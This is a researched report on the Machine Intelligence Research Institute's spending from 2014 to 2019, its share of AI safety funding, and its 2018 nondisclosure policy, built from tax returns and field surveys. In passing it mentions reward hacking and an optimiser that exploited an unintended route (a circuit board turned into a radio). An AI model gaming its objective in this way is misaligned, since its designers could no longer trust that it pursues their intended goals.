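# The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's share of AI safety spending, 2014–2019, and its 2018 nondisclosure policy

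## MIRI, early AI safety research, and why its share matters

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a non-profit in Berkeley, California, that works on the risks of artificial intelligence more capable than people. Eliezer Yudkowsky founded it in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, and it took its present name in 2013. *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden, 2023) describes its original mission as building a safe advanced AI. It later turned to studying the dangers of such a system, though the date of that change is hard to establish.

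In the 2010s, MIRI and related organisations used "AI safety" to mean research intended to keep advanced AI from causing a catastrophe, including human extinction. Much of it concerned alignment, the problem of getting a system to pursue the goals its makers intend. The field was still very small in 2014, when MIRI and the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at the University of Oxford did almost all of the work, according to AI Impacts' *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (2017). By 2016 more than fifty organisations had some explicit AI safety programme, and MIRI was still the largest technical research group among them. MIRI therefore accounted for a fair part of the field's spending in these years. The exact share is less clear, and it matters to an argument about whether the early field gave enough attention to experiments with machine learning.

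### Agent foundations and logical induction

MIRI published its first technical research agenda in December 2014. According to an update to MIRI's *Our new technical research agenda overview* (2014), MIRI retitled the agenda in July 2016, with a title beginning "Agent Foundations", to distinguish it from a second agenda it planned to pursue in parallel.

An agent, in this setting, is any system that takes in information and picks actions in pursuit of a goal. Agent foundations is the mathematical study of what it would mean for an idealized agent to reason well about a world that contains it, to choose well when others can predict its choice, or to trust a successor smarter than itself. Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, argued that in safety-critical work some of this theory has to come before the engineering. They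 drew a comparison with chess. No computer can build the full tree of possible games, but once Claude Shannon had described chess in terms of such a tree in 1950, programmers knew what their practical shortcuts were meant to approximate. Soares and Fallenstein wanted a similar description of general intelligence. They doubted that testing could replace it, since a powerful search process may find options that nobody thought to test for. Their example was a genetic algorithm that was supposed to produce an oscillator but instead turned the tracks of a circuit board into a makeshift radio, which picked up signals from nearby computers.

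One result of this programme was logical induction, a way to assign probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or refuted. Ordinary probability theory can handle uncertainty about the world, such as whether a coin came up heads, but not uncertainty about what follows from things one already knows. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) illustrates the problem with the 87,653rd digit of π. Let φ be the claim that this digit is a 7. If φ is true, it is a truth of mathematics, so it follows from any statement, including 1 + 1 = 2. Probability theory requires that whenever A implies B, Pr(A) ≤ Pr(B). So if φ is true, a perfect probabilistic reasoner would have to be at least as sure of φ as of 1 + 1 = 2, without having computed any digits of π.

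They address this with an imaginary stock market. Every statement has a share that pays $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false, and the reasoner's probability for the statement is the price at which anyone may trade that share. A separate process slowly produces proofs, and in the meantime traders look for prices to exploit. The logical induction criterion requires, roughly, that no trading strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a finite amount. It applies only to strategies that a computer can run in polynomial time, the usual mathematical stand-in for "feasibly."

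If the distant digits of π are as hard to predict as they look, with about one in ten being a 7, a reasoner that kept pricing "the nth digit is a 7" at 30 cents would lose about 20 cents a share on average, forever, to a trader who sold every share. The criterion rules that out, so the price has to settle near 10 cents. Garrabrant and colleagues constructed an algorithm that meets the criterion and proved that the criterion implies many other desirable properties, including that the probabilities become logically consistent in the limit.

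They also called their account "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". The algorithm uses its resources inefficiently, and its guarantees hold only in the long run, with poor bounds on how long that is. MIRI did not see this as much of a failing. Nate Soares, by then its executive director, wrote that machine-learning researchers do not use logical induction and are not supposed to. In *2018 Update*, Soares (2018) was pleased that there was now a theory of how to assign sensible probabilities to mathematical facts, when a few years earlier nobody could write one down. MIRI calls this sort of gain "deconfusion", which means making a topic clear enough to think about without talking nonsense.

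### The other groups

The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) in 2005. In 2014 it worked mainly on large strategic questions and did a little technical research. It closed on 16 April 2024.

The Center for Human-Compatible AI at the University of California, Berkeley, was founded in 2016. Stuart Russell, co-author of a standard AI textbook, leads it, and much of its research is on machines that learn what people want by observing them. Ought was a small start-up that gathered evidence on whether people can break a hard task into pieces small enough for a person to check. A proposed training method called iterated amplification depends on this being possible.

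The other two groups were teams inside AI companies. DeepMind, which Google owns, released AI Safety Gridworlds, a set of toy environments in which the leading algorithms of the day behaved unsafely. OpenAI, a lab in San Francisco, released Safety Gym, a set of navigation tasks with hazards to avoid. These teams started small. At the end of 2016, MIRI had seven research fellows. AI Impacts estimated that DeepMind's safety group then had three to four full-time equivalents, most of them new, and put safety staff at OpenAI and Google Brain (another Google research team) at between 0.5 and 1.5. The DeepMind estimate was based on anecdotal hiring information.

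### Theoretical and empirical research

Theoretical research produces definitions, proofs or conceptual arguments. Empirical research gets its results from training, running or testing actual systems, usually machine-learning systems. A practical way to tell them apart is to ask what a sceptic would have to check. A sceptic would check the proofs for logical induction, and for the gridworlds would check what the algorithms did when DeepMind's researchers ran them.

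Published classifications of the field make a similar division, but by subject. *Ten Hard Problems in Artificial Intelligence We Must Get Right* (2024) reports a data-driven survey that found five clusters in the alignment literature. The "foundational" cluster includes agent foundations, and the "empirical" cluster includes safe reinforcement learning and reward learning. Subject is only a rough guide to method, since a paper on reward learning can consist entirely of theorems.

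The line is harder to draw when the work includes software. The 2014 agenda mentions a model of the prisoner's dilemma in which each player can read the other's source code and acts on what it can prove about the opponent. The model had a working implementation in the programming language Haskell. This case is still fairly easy to classify, because the proofs establish the result whether or not anyone runs the program.

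MIRI's later work is harder to classify. *MIRI 2017 fundraiser and strategy update* (2017) announced that the institute was exploring new research directions while continuing with agent foundations, and in a review of that year MIRI described the new projects as relying much more on hands-on programming. Soares explained that the researchers were building software systems to test their intuitions. This is a kind of experiment, but it tests ideas about reasoning or optimization in general. Soares conceded that, for the moment, the case for progress rested mostly on abstract arguments, with only weak support from demonstrations.

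A software experiment done to test a theory fits neither definition cleanly. Such an experiment can also be empirical without being about machine learning, though people tend to conflate the two. MIRI's new programme could therefore count as empirical and still offer nothing to a critic who wanted more experiments on neural networks. Soares said explicitly that the aim was not to make current systems more robust, and one of the programme's themes was to find a foundation for optimization other than the methods that train neural networks.

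Work closer to mainstream machine learning had a marginal place in MIRI's public plans. For 2018, MIRI sorted its alignment research into five categories, four of which were branches of the theory of agents. MIRI's *2018 research plans and predictions* assigned progress on the machine-learning agenda to the fifth category, "other", if that progress turned out to be less connected to agent foundations.

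### Did early AI safety neglect machine learning?

People in the field disagree about this. Those who think it did point out that deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks on large amounts of data, transformed AI research from 2012, while the people most worried about AI kept writing about idealized agents. They have a good case for the start of the period. Burden calls the work before 2014 "largely theoretical". According to AI Impacts, the field in 2014 was split about evenly between strategy work at FHI and a technical agenda at MIRI that placed "little emphasis on deep learning".

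Those who think it did not can point to how quickly this changed. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper, set out five problems that machine-learning researchers could work on directly, including reward hacking, where a system scores well in a way its designers did not intend, and distributional shift, where conditions in use differ from those in training. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) credits that paper with turning philosophers' concerns into a technical agenda. The gridworlds, Safety Gym and small-scale experiments on iterated amplification all followed before the end of 2019. In Burden's history, MIRI looks like the exception by then, because its work on "embedded agency", a later framing of much of the agent foundations agenda, had not moved to a strong empirical focus on neural networks when most other programmes had.

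Part of the disagreement is over whether more experiments would have been worthwhile. Soares and Fallenstein held that most of the practical work of aligning smarter-than-human systems could not begin without working designs for them, but that some of the theoretical work could. Soares added in 2018 that even major progress on robustness would leave systems built on current principles too opaque to align. The main objection is that rigorous frameworks take a long time to develop. Burden judges that if deep learning scales to superintelligence fairly straightforwardly, MIRI's approach has poor chances of producing results soon enough. Spending data cannot settle this disagreement, but they can help show how the field used its money.

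MIRI's weight bears on that through a weighted average. Let *s* be MIRI's share of the field's spending, *t* the fraction of MIRI's spending that went to theoretical work, and *u* the same fraction for everybody else. The theoretical fraction of the whole field is then

*s* × *t* + (1 − *s*) × *u*.

Suppose, for illustration, that all of MIRI's work was theoretical and a fifth of everyone else's was. If MIRI accounted for half of all spending, theory would make up 60% of the field. If MIRI accounted for a tenth, theory would make up 28%. Accusing the whole field of neglect on the basis of MIRI's papers therefore requires MIRI's share to be large, while answering that charge by citing DeepMind and OpenAI requires it to be small. The fraction of MIRI's work that was theoretical is also uncertain, especially after November 2018, when MIRI announced that most new results would stay internal by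 default. Changing that fraction from 0 to 1 changes the field's total by exactly MIRI's share of spending, so the smaller that share is, the less the unpublished work can affect the overall balance.

### What a share of the field measures

MIRI's share is its spending divided by the field's total, and the first figure is much more reliable than the second. MIRI's spending appears in the annual tax returns it files as an American charity. No such return exists for a whole research field, so AI Impacts had to assemble its total from budgets, websites and conversations. For company teams, it multiplied a rough guess at researchers' time by $300,000 per person.

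Total spending also depends on which organisations count as part of the field. AI Impacts counted those working explicitly to reduce existential risk from superintelligence. This included outreach and rationality training but excluded mainstream computer science on topics such as verification, however useful that might prove. A wider definition would lower MIRI's share even if MIRI's own spending stayed the same. Counting only technical research would tend to raise the share, but MIRI also did a good deal of outreach, and its spending on that would have to be excluded too.

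MIRI's share also depends on whether one counts money when it is granted or when it is spent, because a grant announced in one year may pay for work over the next three. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, awarded a round of AI safety grants in 2015. AI Impacts assumed that the recipients spent none of the money that year, 37% of it in 2016, 31% in 2017 and the rest later. On that schedule, a $1 million award adds $1 million to the 2015 total if counted when granted, but nothing to 2015 and $370,000 to 2016 if counted when spent. Counting grants would therefore understate MIRI's share of the work under way in 2015. Spending is the better measure of what researchers were doing in a given year. It also makes it easier to avoid counting the same dollar twice when one organisation passes a grant on to another, although AI Impacts was not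 certain it had caught every case.

Even a perfectly accurate spending figure would not measure effort, because companies pay much more per researcher than non-profits do. At the end of 2016, MIRI employed roughly half to two thirds of the technical safety researchers at the four groups whose headcounts AI Impacts estimated (MIRI, DeepMind, OpenAI and Google Brain). In the AI Impacts model, a researcher who left a lightly funded non-profit for OpenAI became about ten times as expensive, and several key people did leave non-profit and academic groups for companies. If non-profits and companies each had ten researchers and their costs differed by that much, the non-profits would have half of the researchers but only about 9% of the spending.

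Counting papers would give yet another figure for MIRI's share. *Logical Induction* runs to well over a hundred pages but counts as one paper, the same as a short workshop note. The count also depends on whether researchers choose to publish. Soares remarked in 2018 on no longer putting much time into writing papers, which can make an institute's paper count fall even as its staff and budget grow.

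## What MIRI's tax filings show

MIRI reports its income and expenses for each calendar year on a tax return called Form 990. The table's figures come from *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Inc*, an entry in the news organisation ProPublica's database of charity returns.

| Year | Expenses | Revenue | Revenue ÷ expenses | Net assets at year end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | $947,787 | $1,127,845 | 1.2 | $2,186,119 |
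| 2015 | $1,652,563 | $1,659,357 | 1.0 | $2,256,838 |
| 2016 | $1,764,736 | $2,358,852 | 1.3 | $3,103,359 |
| 2017 | $2,123,167 | $5,937,897 | 2.8 | $7,646,931 |
| 2018 | $3,660,550 | $5,708,399 | 1.6 | $8,905,891 |
| 2019 | $6,050,067 | $4,756,765 | 0.8 | $8,620,818 |
| Total | $16,198,870 | $21,549,115 | 1.3 | |

MIRI spent about $16.2 million from 2014 through 2019 and took in about $21.5 million. Its annual expenses grew more than sixfold over the period. The last two years account for 60% of the spending, and 2019 alone for 37%, so the six-year total mostly reflects MIRI at the end of the period. MIRI announced in 2018 that most of its results would stay internal, and 2019 is the only full year in the period after that announcement.

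### Expenses or revenue

The choice between expenses and revenue matters most in 2017, when MIRI's revenue was 2.8 times its expenses. If everyone else in the field had spent $10 million that year, a round number used only for illustration, MIRI's share would be 18% based on its expenses and 37% based on its revenue. Looking only at revenue would also make MIRI appear to shrink between 2017 and 2019, when its revenue fell by a fifth but its expenses nearly tripled.

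MIRI had a surplus in 2017 largely because donations came too late in the year for it to spend much of the money. Donors gave $2,504,625 in December alone, according to MIRI's *Fundraising success* (2018). Most of the surplus went into reserves, and in 2019 MIRI spent $1.3 million more than it took in.

Revenue also depends more on accounting rules than expenses do. In 2014 MIRI switched from cash accounting, which records money when it changes hands, to accrual accounting, which records it when it is earned or owed. Siviq's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Inc*, a line-by-line copy of the tax return, shows that because of this switch, 2014 revenue is $1.13 million on the return but $1.63 million in MIRI's financial statements. For 2018, Siviq gives revenue of $5.71 million on the return and $4.92 million in the audited statements, probably because the audited statements include changes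 in the value of investments MIRI still held, which Form 990 revenue leaves out. In both years, expenses match to the dollar in the two documents.

Outside accountants checked the figures for every year. MIRI's *Transparency and Financials* lists an accountant's review, which is a lighter check than an audit, for 2014 and 2015, and an auditor's report for every year from 2016 on.

### What drove the growth

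MIRI had planned to stop growing at a budget of $3–4 million and 13 to 17 research staff. It dropped that ceiling in December 2017, when it set a goal of hiring around ten researchers in two years, most of them software engineers (MIRI 2017). The new research directions needed people who could program experiments, and MIRI expected such people to be easier to find than mathematicians able to work independently. It could afford to try this expansion because of the donations it received in 2017.

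It came close to the goal. MIRI (2019) reported in December that it had added eight research staff, and that a ninth would bring the team to 20 in February. This implies that the team grew from 11 researchers to 19 in two years, a factor of about 1.7, while annual expenses grew by a factor of 2.8. Based on those year-end headcounts, MIRI spent about $193,000 per researcher in 2017 and $318,000 in 2019, including overheads. The 2019 figure is slightly above the $300,000 per person that AI Impacts had assumed for company safety teams, though company costs may also have risen by then.

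Wages and officers' compensation rose from $1.17 million in 2017 to $3.21 million in 2019, which accounts for just over half of the increase in total expenses. Some of the increase in pay went to existing staff. MIRI (2018) explained that some staff had asked for fairly low salaries to keep costs down, and that this no longer made much sense for an organisation of its size. Soares's salary, for example, rose from $70,000 in 2017 to $128,290 in 2019.

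MIRI also began paying competitive salaries for senior engineers. Edward Kmett, a well-known Haskell developer, joined in 2018 and earned $428,513 in 2019. That was 7% of MIRI's expenses for the year, and slightly more than its three paid officers received together, benefits included.

Recruitment was another large cost. In 2018 MIRI ran eight all-expenses-paid workshops for programmers and computer scientists interested in AI risk, and hosted nine research interns for about two and a half months each. MIRI's *2018 in review* (2019) puts the cost of the internships at about $170,000. One workshop participant joined the staff full-time and four became interns. Other participants went to different safety organisations, so some of MIRI's recruitment spending helped staff those organisations.

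### Forecasts and results

MIRI published budget forecasts, usually with its end-of-year appeals for donations. From 2018 on it spent well above the first forecast for each year.

| Year | First forecast | Later forecasts | MIRI's own final figure | Form 990 expenses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | $1.83M | | $1.73M | $1.76M |
| 2017 | $2–2.2M | $2.25M, then $1.9M | just below $2.1M | $2.12M |
| 2018 | $2.8M | $3.5M | just over $3.75M | $3.66M |
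| 2019 | $3.5M | $4.8M | about $6M | $6.05M |

In its review of 2017, MIRI said the largest deviation from its budget came from researchers on its machine-learning agenda leaving for other projects. The part of its public programme closest to mainstream machine learning therefore lost people just before the budget began to grow quickly.

Late in 2018, MIRI raised its spending forecast for the year from $2.8 million to $3.5 million because it had found more uses for the 2017 donations than it expected. By its own count, it spent just over $3.75 million. Besides the workshops and internships, it spent about $300,000 on securing, renovating and fitting out a new office in Berkeley. It had to take the lease from November 2018 although it could not move in until January, and the open layout did not suit researchers.

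The 2018 return shows about $90,000 less spending than MIRI's own total. MIRI gave the renovation as an example of why the two would differ. Accountants spread the cost of a renovation over several years, so only part of it counts as an expense in the first year. The return is consistent with this, since the book value of MIRI's property and equipment rose by $137,303 even after $82,198 of depreciation. That implies MIRI bought about $220,000 of such assets and charged only part of the cost to that year.

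The forecast for 2019 was further off. In November 2018, MIRI expected "business-as-usual" spending of $4.8 million, with a range of $4.4 million to $5.5 million. The forecast excluded the cost of moving offices, which MIRI thought was hard to predict and would probably be very large over the next couple of years. Actual expenses were $6.05 million. A year later, MIRI acknowledged that its spending fell outside the range, but said it was in line with the higher end of estimates it had revised internally in early 2019.

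Moving costs probably explain little of the gap, since MIRI had already paid for much of the new office in 2018. Hiring probably explains more. MIRI had said its forecast was uncertain mostly because it didn't know how many researchers it would hire, and it added about six between that forecast and the end of 2019. But salaries cannot explain the whole gap, because pay rose by $1.27 million between the 2018 and 2019 returns and all other expenses rose by $1.12 million.

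### Where the money came from

The largest institutional donor was Open Philanthropy (called Coefficient Giving since November 2025), a grantmaker closely tied to the foundation Good Ventures. The table lists Open Philanthropy's grants to MIRI in the period and other large gifts whose amounts and dates are known.

| Date | Donor | Amount | Terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2016 | Open Philanthropy | $500,000 | General support |
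| May 2017 | Anonymous Ethereum investor | $1.01M | In cryptocurrency |
| October 2017 | Open Philanthropy | $3,750,000 | $1.25M a year for three years |
| December 2017 | Vitalik Buterin | $763,970 | In cryptocurrency |
| December 2017 | Christian Calderon | $367,575 | In cryptocurrency |
| 2017 | Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative | $200,000 | More than one grant |
| June 2018 | Open Philanthropy | $150,000 | Retraining programme |
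| 2018 | Second anonymous Ethereum investor | $1.02M | Through a fund for Canadian donors |
| 2018 | Long-Term Future Fund | $529,000 | Two grants |
| February 2019 | Open Philanthropy | $2,652,500 | Over two years |
| Announced April 2019 | Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative | $600,000 | |

Good Ventures' *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* (2016) gives the date of the first Open Philanthropy grant. The second was a much larger renewal. Open Philanthropy explained in *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* (2017) that it now aimed to cover about half of MIRI's annual budget. MIRI wrote in *A major grant from the Open Philanthropy Project* (2017) that $1.25 million a year was half of a conservative estimate of what it could usefully spend from 2018 to 2020. MIRI's spending soon exceeded that estimate, and the yearly instalment came to about a third of its expenses in 2018 and a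 fifth in 2019.

MIRI (2019) announced a further grant from Open Philanthropy of $2,112,500 over two years. Open Philanthropy set the amount by averaging the votes of a small committee. The total in its *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* (2019) is higher because it gave more money that November. The smaller 2018 grant, which Good Ventures' *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* (2018) dates to June, paid for people with technical skills to spend three to six months preparing for a career in AI safety.

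These four awards add up to $7.05 million, but some of it was for 2020. By MIRI's account, Open Philanthropy's support was worth $1.4 million in 2018 and about $2.31 million in 2019. Adding the 2016 grant and the first $1.25 million instalment in 2017 brings the total to about $5.5 million, a quarter of MIRI's revenue for the six years. This total excludes the money added in November 2019, some of which may have arrived that year.

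Cryptocurrency donors were briefly about as important to MIRI as Open Philanthropy. In 2017, when cryptocurrency prices were soaring, they gave roughly 42% of the $5.85 million MIRI raised, mainly in Bitcoin and Ethereum. They included Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, and a group of professional poker players that gave $295,899 in Bitcoin through a matching campaign. Without any cryptocurrency, MIRI would still have raised about $3.4 million that year, one and a half times its 2016 total. The cryptocurrency share fell to 23% in 2018.

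MIRI's income for 2014 and 2015 is harder to trace. Its transparency page lists the Thiel Foundation and the Skype developer Jaan Tallinn among donors who have each given at least $500,000, but it doesn't give yearly amounts. The date of one well-known gift is also uncertain. Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* dates a $500,000 donation from Jed McCaleb, made in the cryptocurrency XRP, to around January 2014, but MIRI counted an XRP gift from McCaleb among its 2013 contributions, of which it made up a third.

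Smaller donors mattered more in those years. The summer 2015 appeal raised $631,957 from 263 people (Soares, 2015), equal to 38% of the year's revenue. The 2016 appeal fell about $160,000 short of its $750,000 target, but later donations made up the difference. In December 2019 MIRI asked for $1 million and raised $601,120. According to Timelines, the possible reasons MIRI later considered for the shortfall included lower cryptocurrency prices and its nondisclosure policy, which made its research harder for donors to evaluate.

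### What the returns cannot show

Form 990 does not divide research into theoretical and empirical work. On the 2018 return, MIRI reported a single research programme costing $2,559,476, or 70% of its expenses. Its description of that programme covers both the existing research agenda and the new research directions but does not give a separate amount for either.

Even that figure includes more than research in the narrow sense. MIRI reported $2,625,763 of programme spending in 2018, only $66,287 more than the research entry. Programme spending included $265,903 for conferences and meetings, so at least $199,616 of that must be in the research entry. The recruitment workshops probably accounted for much of the conference spending.

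The 2014 return has a different problem, because MIRI combined research and outreach in one entry of $418,511. It reported another $480,755 in management and general costs, including $107,971 in legal fees. Research therefore made up at most 44% of MIRI's spending in 2014. Total expenses are still the fairest figure to compare with other organisations' whole budgets, but they overstate MIRI's research spending, most of all in the early years.

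The returns may also include money that MIRI handled for others. MIRI housed AI Impacts, the independent project that produced the early estimates of field spending, and administered its finances. Open Philanthropy recommended $100,000 over two years to AI Impacts "via the Machine Intelligence Research Institute", in a grant that a later Open Philanthropy page dates to June 2018. An earlier grant of $32,000 came in December 2016. The two grants total less than 1% of MIRI's revenue over the period, but AI Impacts may have had other donors. In 2018, MIRI excluded money earmarked for AI Impacts from its own fundraising total. A field total that lists AI Impacts separately and takes MIRI's expenses from Form 990 could count the same spending twice.

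MIRI does not appear to have published how it divided its budget or staff between agent foundations and the new research directions. Its 2018 accounts sort costs into personnel, programme activities and the cost of doing business. Its statements about hiring give a rough indication of the division. It wanted mostly engineers, and in November 2018 it was still recruiting for agent foundations, but "at a much slower pace".

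If all eight researchers added by December 2019 worked on the new directions and everyone else worked on agent foundations, the new directions had 8 of 19 researchers, or 42%. MIRI had already hired its first two engineers, Jesse Liptrap and Nick Tarleton, before the count of eight began, which suggests that the real figure was higher. But one of the eight, Evan Hubinger, had published plans to work on a different problem, how to make sure that a trained system really pursues the goal it was trained on. Another new hire, Kmett, told other Haskell developers in December 2018 that the nondisclosure policy would not affect the openness of Kmett's own work, according to Timelines. Spending on engineers is therefore not a reliable measure of spending on undisclosed research.

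## MIRI's share of all AI safety spending

Working out MIRI's share also requires a total for the whole field. The best source for the early years is a count AI Impacts published in February 2017, covering 2014 to 2016 with a forecast for 2017. Sebastian Farquhar compiled it with funding from the Future of Life Institute and first posted it on the Centre for Effective Altruism's blog. No similar count seems to exist for 2018 or 2019, so MIRI's share in those years has to be estimated from rougher figures.

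### Farquhar's count

Farquhar included projects that described themselves as focused on AI safety, and others that people in the field pointed out. For organisations that worked only partly on AI safety, Farquhar estimated the relevant portion of the budget from their mix of projects. The count leaves out near-term AI policy and mainstream computer science. Farquhar thought it did "moderately-well" at capturing the people who explicitly saw themselves as working on AI safety.

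| $ millions | 2014 | 2015 | 2016 | 2017 (forecast) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical research at non-profits | 0.95 | 1.65 | 1.84 | 2.08 |
| Technical research at companies | 0 | 0.70 | 1.60 | 2.10 |
| Technical research at universities | 0 | 0 | 1.22 | 1.48 |
| Strategy | 0.80 | 0.93 | 1.50 | 2.14 |
| Ethics, outreach and rationality training | 0 | 0 | 0.40 | 1.26 |
| Total | 1.75 | 3.28 | 6.56 | 9.09 |

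(The entries for 2017 add up to $9.06 million, a small discrepancy in the original.)

The first row covers essentially only MIRI, which Farquhar described as the only non-profit doing technical research. The row's entries for 2014 and 2015 match MIRI's tax returns to the nearest $10,000. The 2016 entry is $90,000 higher than the $1.75 million that Farquhar gives elsewhere as MIRI's budget, because it adds a Future of Life Institute grant as a separate item. MIRI's budget presumably already included what it spent from that grant, so this looks like the double counting that Farquhar warned about. It inflates the 2016 total by only about 1%.

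Farquhar guessed how much time the company teams' researchers spent on safety, based on conversations with some of them and with people outside the companies. At $300,000 per person, which was meant to cover overheads and computing, the $1.6 million for 2016 corresponds to a little over five full-time people. DeepMind accounted for about $1 million of that, OpenAI for $450,000 and Google Brain for $150,000. The 2015 figure implies just over two full-time people across all the companies.

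Nearly all of the university money came from the Future of Life Institute's 2015 grants, which Farquhar spread over 2016 and later years. The percentages for each year came from aggregate data and would be wrong for many individual projects. On this schedule, the grants made up about $1.75 million of the 2016 total across all types of work, more than a quarter.

The shares below are MIRI's expenses, as listed in ProPublica's database, divided by Farquhar's totals. Farquhar did not calculate MIRI's share. The total for 2017 is the $10.5 million in Farquhar's chart, which is higher than the total in the table because it includes an allowance for rationality training.

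| Year | MIRI's expenses | Field total | MIRI's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | $0.95M | $1.75M | 54% |
| 2015 | $1.65M | $3.28M | 50% |
| 2016 | $1.76M | $6.56M | 27% |
| 2017 | $2.12M | $10.5M (forecast) | 20% |

MIRI's share fell even though its spending more than doubled. Its spending kept pace with the field's in 2015, when MIRI and the companies each added about $0.7 million. Most of the drop came in 2016, when MIRI's expenses rose by only 7%. The field's total doubled that year as grant money reached universities and the company teams grew. Between 2014 and 2016, companies accounted for a third of the field's growth, universities for a quarter and MIRI for about a sixth.

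Some of this growth came from researchers who moved to companies, where they cost more to employ. Farquhar allowed in a footnote that a researcher could conceivably be ten times more valuable at DeepMind, in which case the higher spending would not be misleading.

### How much the early shares depend on assumptions

Farquhar called the $300,000 assumption very loose, so the next table changes only the cost per person and keeps Farquhar's estimates of researchers' time. The 2014 share stays at 54% throughout because the count includes no company spending for that year.

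| Cost per company researcher | 2015 | 2016 | 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $150,000 | 56% | 31% | 22% |
| $300,000 (Farquhar's figure) | 50% | 27% | 20% |
| $600,000 | 42% | 22% | 17% |
| $1,000,000 | 34% | 17% | 14% |

Doubling the estimated cost of the teams lowers MIRI's share by between three and nine percentage points. The teams were still so small that even a large error in their cost would not change the finding that MIRI's share fell from about half to between a seventh and a quarter.

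The estimates of time could also be wrong. Most of DeepMind's safety researchers joined at the end of 2016, but its estimated spending of $1 million is enough to pay more than three people for the whole year. If DeepMind had instead spent $400,000, as in 2015, the field's total for 2016 would be $5.96 million and MIRI's share would be 30%.

The timing of the Future of Life Institute grants mainly affects MIRI's 2015 share. If the recipients had followed the same schedule but started a year earlier, spending 37% of the money in 2015 and 31% in 2016, the 2015 total would be about $5 million and MIRI's share would be 33% instead of 50%. Its 2016 share would barely change. This is an extreme case, because the institute only made the awards during 2015, but it shows that the 50% figure depends on how quickly universities started work.

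The 2014 total is MIRI's budget plus $800,000 for FHI, a figure that Farquhar got from a conversation. FHI also studied other risks, so someone had to judge how much of its work concerned AI. MIRI's share would be 65% if the right figure for FHI were $500,000, and 44% if it were $1.2 million.

#### Changing the scope

MIRI's share looks much larger when only technical research is counted, at nearly all the spending in 2014, 70% in 2015 and 38% in both 2016 and 2017. But these percentages count MIRI's whole budget as technical research. If research made up 70% of its expenses in 2016, as it did in 2018, its share of technical spending that year would be 30%. Even that would be slightly too low, because the total would still include the other groups' overheads.

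The totals count rationality training inconsistently. The Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), which runs workshops on reasoning, spent $920,000 in 2015, according to Farquhar, but the 2015 total includes none of this and the 2016 total includes only $40,000 for CFAR. Farquhar's table leaves the 2017 amount open, while the chart includes all of an assumed $1 million in CFAR spending. About $1 million of the apparent growth between 2016 and 2017 therefore comes from a change in what the total includes.

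Adding $1 million to the table's $9.09 million gives $10.09 million, not $10.5 million, and Farquhar does not explain the remaining $0.4 million. Without CFAR, MIRI's 2017 share is 23%, which is probably better to compare with the 27% for 2016 because it leaves out most of the change in scope.

A much wider definition of AI safety spending would change MIRI's share more than any of these adjustments. Farquhar left out mainstream computer science because its relevance was hard to judge and its budgets hard to find. Counting a hypothetical $10 million of such work in 2016 would lower MIRI's share from 27% to 11%. The estimates of 54%, 50%, 27% and 20% are therefore shares of spending within a small community that thought of itself as working on AI safety.

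#### The 2017 forecast

The 2017 total is the least reliable of the four. Farquhar published it at the start of the year and called the data for it "a very loose guess". It included rough assumptions about how fast research centres could hire, and Farquhar had not interviewed the centres to check them. The Center for Human-Compatible AI, for example, is listed at $50,000 for 2016 and $500,000 for 2017. Farquhar also expected company teams to grow, although the companies had not publicly committed to expanding them.

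The forecast of $2.08 million for MIRI itself was close to its actual expenses of $2.12 million. The overall forecast left out a centre that the machine-learning researcher Yoshua Bengio was planning and the next round of grants from the Future of Life Institute. The MIT Media Lab had also just announced a $27 million centre, but had not said exactly what it would do.

In March 2017, Open Philanthropy (2017) announced a $30 million grant to OpenAI, at $10 million a year for three years. As part of the arrangement, Holden Karnofsky, Open Philanthropy's executive director, joined OpenAI's board to help oversee its safety and governance work. Farquhar had forecast $450,000 for OpenAI's safety research. Replacing that figure with $10 million would almost double the field's total for 2017 and reduce MIRI's share to 11%.

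This grant was general support, which OpenAI could use for any of its work, so not all of it should be counted as spending on AI safety research. Nothing in the announcement implies that the grant gave OpenAI twenty times as many safety researchers. Still, the donor made the grant to reduce risks from AI, so someone adding up donations for AI safety would include it. The difference between what donors give for AI safety and what researchers spend on it matters more in the figures for 2018 and 2019.

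### The missing counts for 2018 and 2019

Farquhar's exercise would have been harder to repeat by 2018. The field had more organisations, and outsiders often didn't know how many people worked on a company's safety team or how many students a university group had taken on.

One informal tally from September 2018 listed 37 researchers outside MIRI who focused on safety and another 38 who worked on it part-time. If each full-time researcher cost $300,000 and the part-timers spent half their time on safety, their safety work would cost $16.8 million. Adding MIRI's $3.66 million in expenses brings the total to about $20.5 million, of which MIRI's share is 18%.

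This is only a check on the order of magnitude. The tally leaves out strategy and outreach, and including them would raise the total. But many of the people counted probably worked at universities, where a researcher costs much less than $300,000, and the guess that part-timers spent half their time on safety could easily be wrong. If they spent a quarter of their time on it, the total would be about $17.6 million and MIRI's share would be 21%.

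### The $40 million estimate for 2019

The best available figure for 2019 comes from *How are resources in effective altruism allocated across issues?* (2021), by 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives career advice. 80,000 Hours estimated that people in effective altruism directed $416 million to all causes in 2019, and that $40 million of this, or 10%, went to reducing risks from AI. MIRI's expenses of $6.05 million were 15% of that $40 million.

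80,000 Hours relied mostly on Open Philanthropy's grants database. It averaged the grants in each area from 2017 to 2019, then made small adjustments. It also guessed that smaller donors gave $30 million a year to causes concerned with the long-term future and to building effective altruism, and added this to the total. It divided the $30 million among the causes according to its own impressions, so an unknown part of the $40 million depends on two guesses. It made these estimates in early 2020, did not check them with the people involved and advised readers to treat them as "extremely rough".

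Averaging over three years makes sense for grants because they are large and irregular. A database that assigns grants to the year they were awarded would count all of Open Philanthropy's two-year grant to MIRI in 2019 and all of its earlier three-year grant in 2017.

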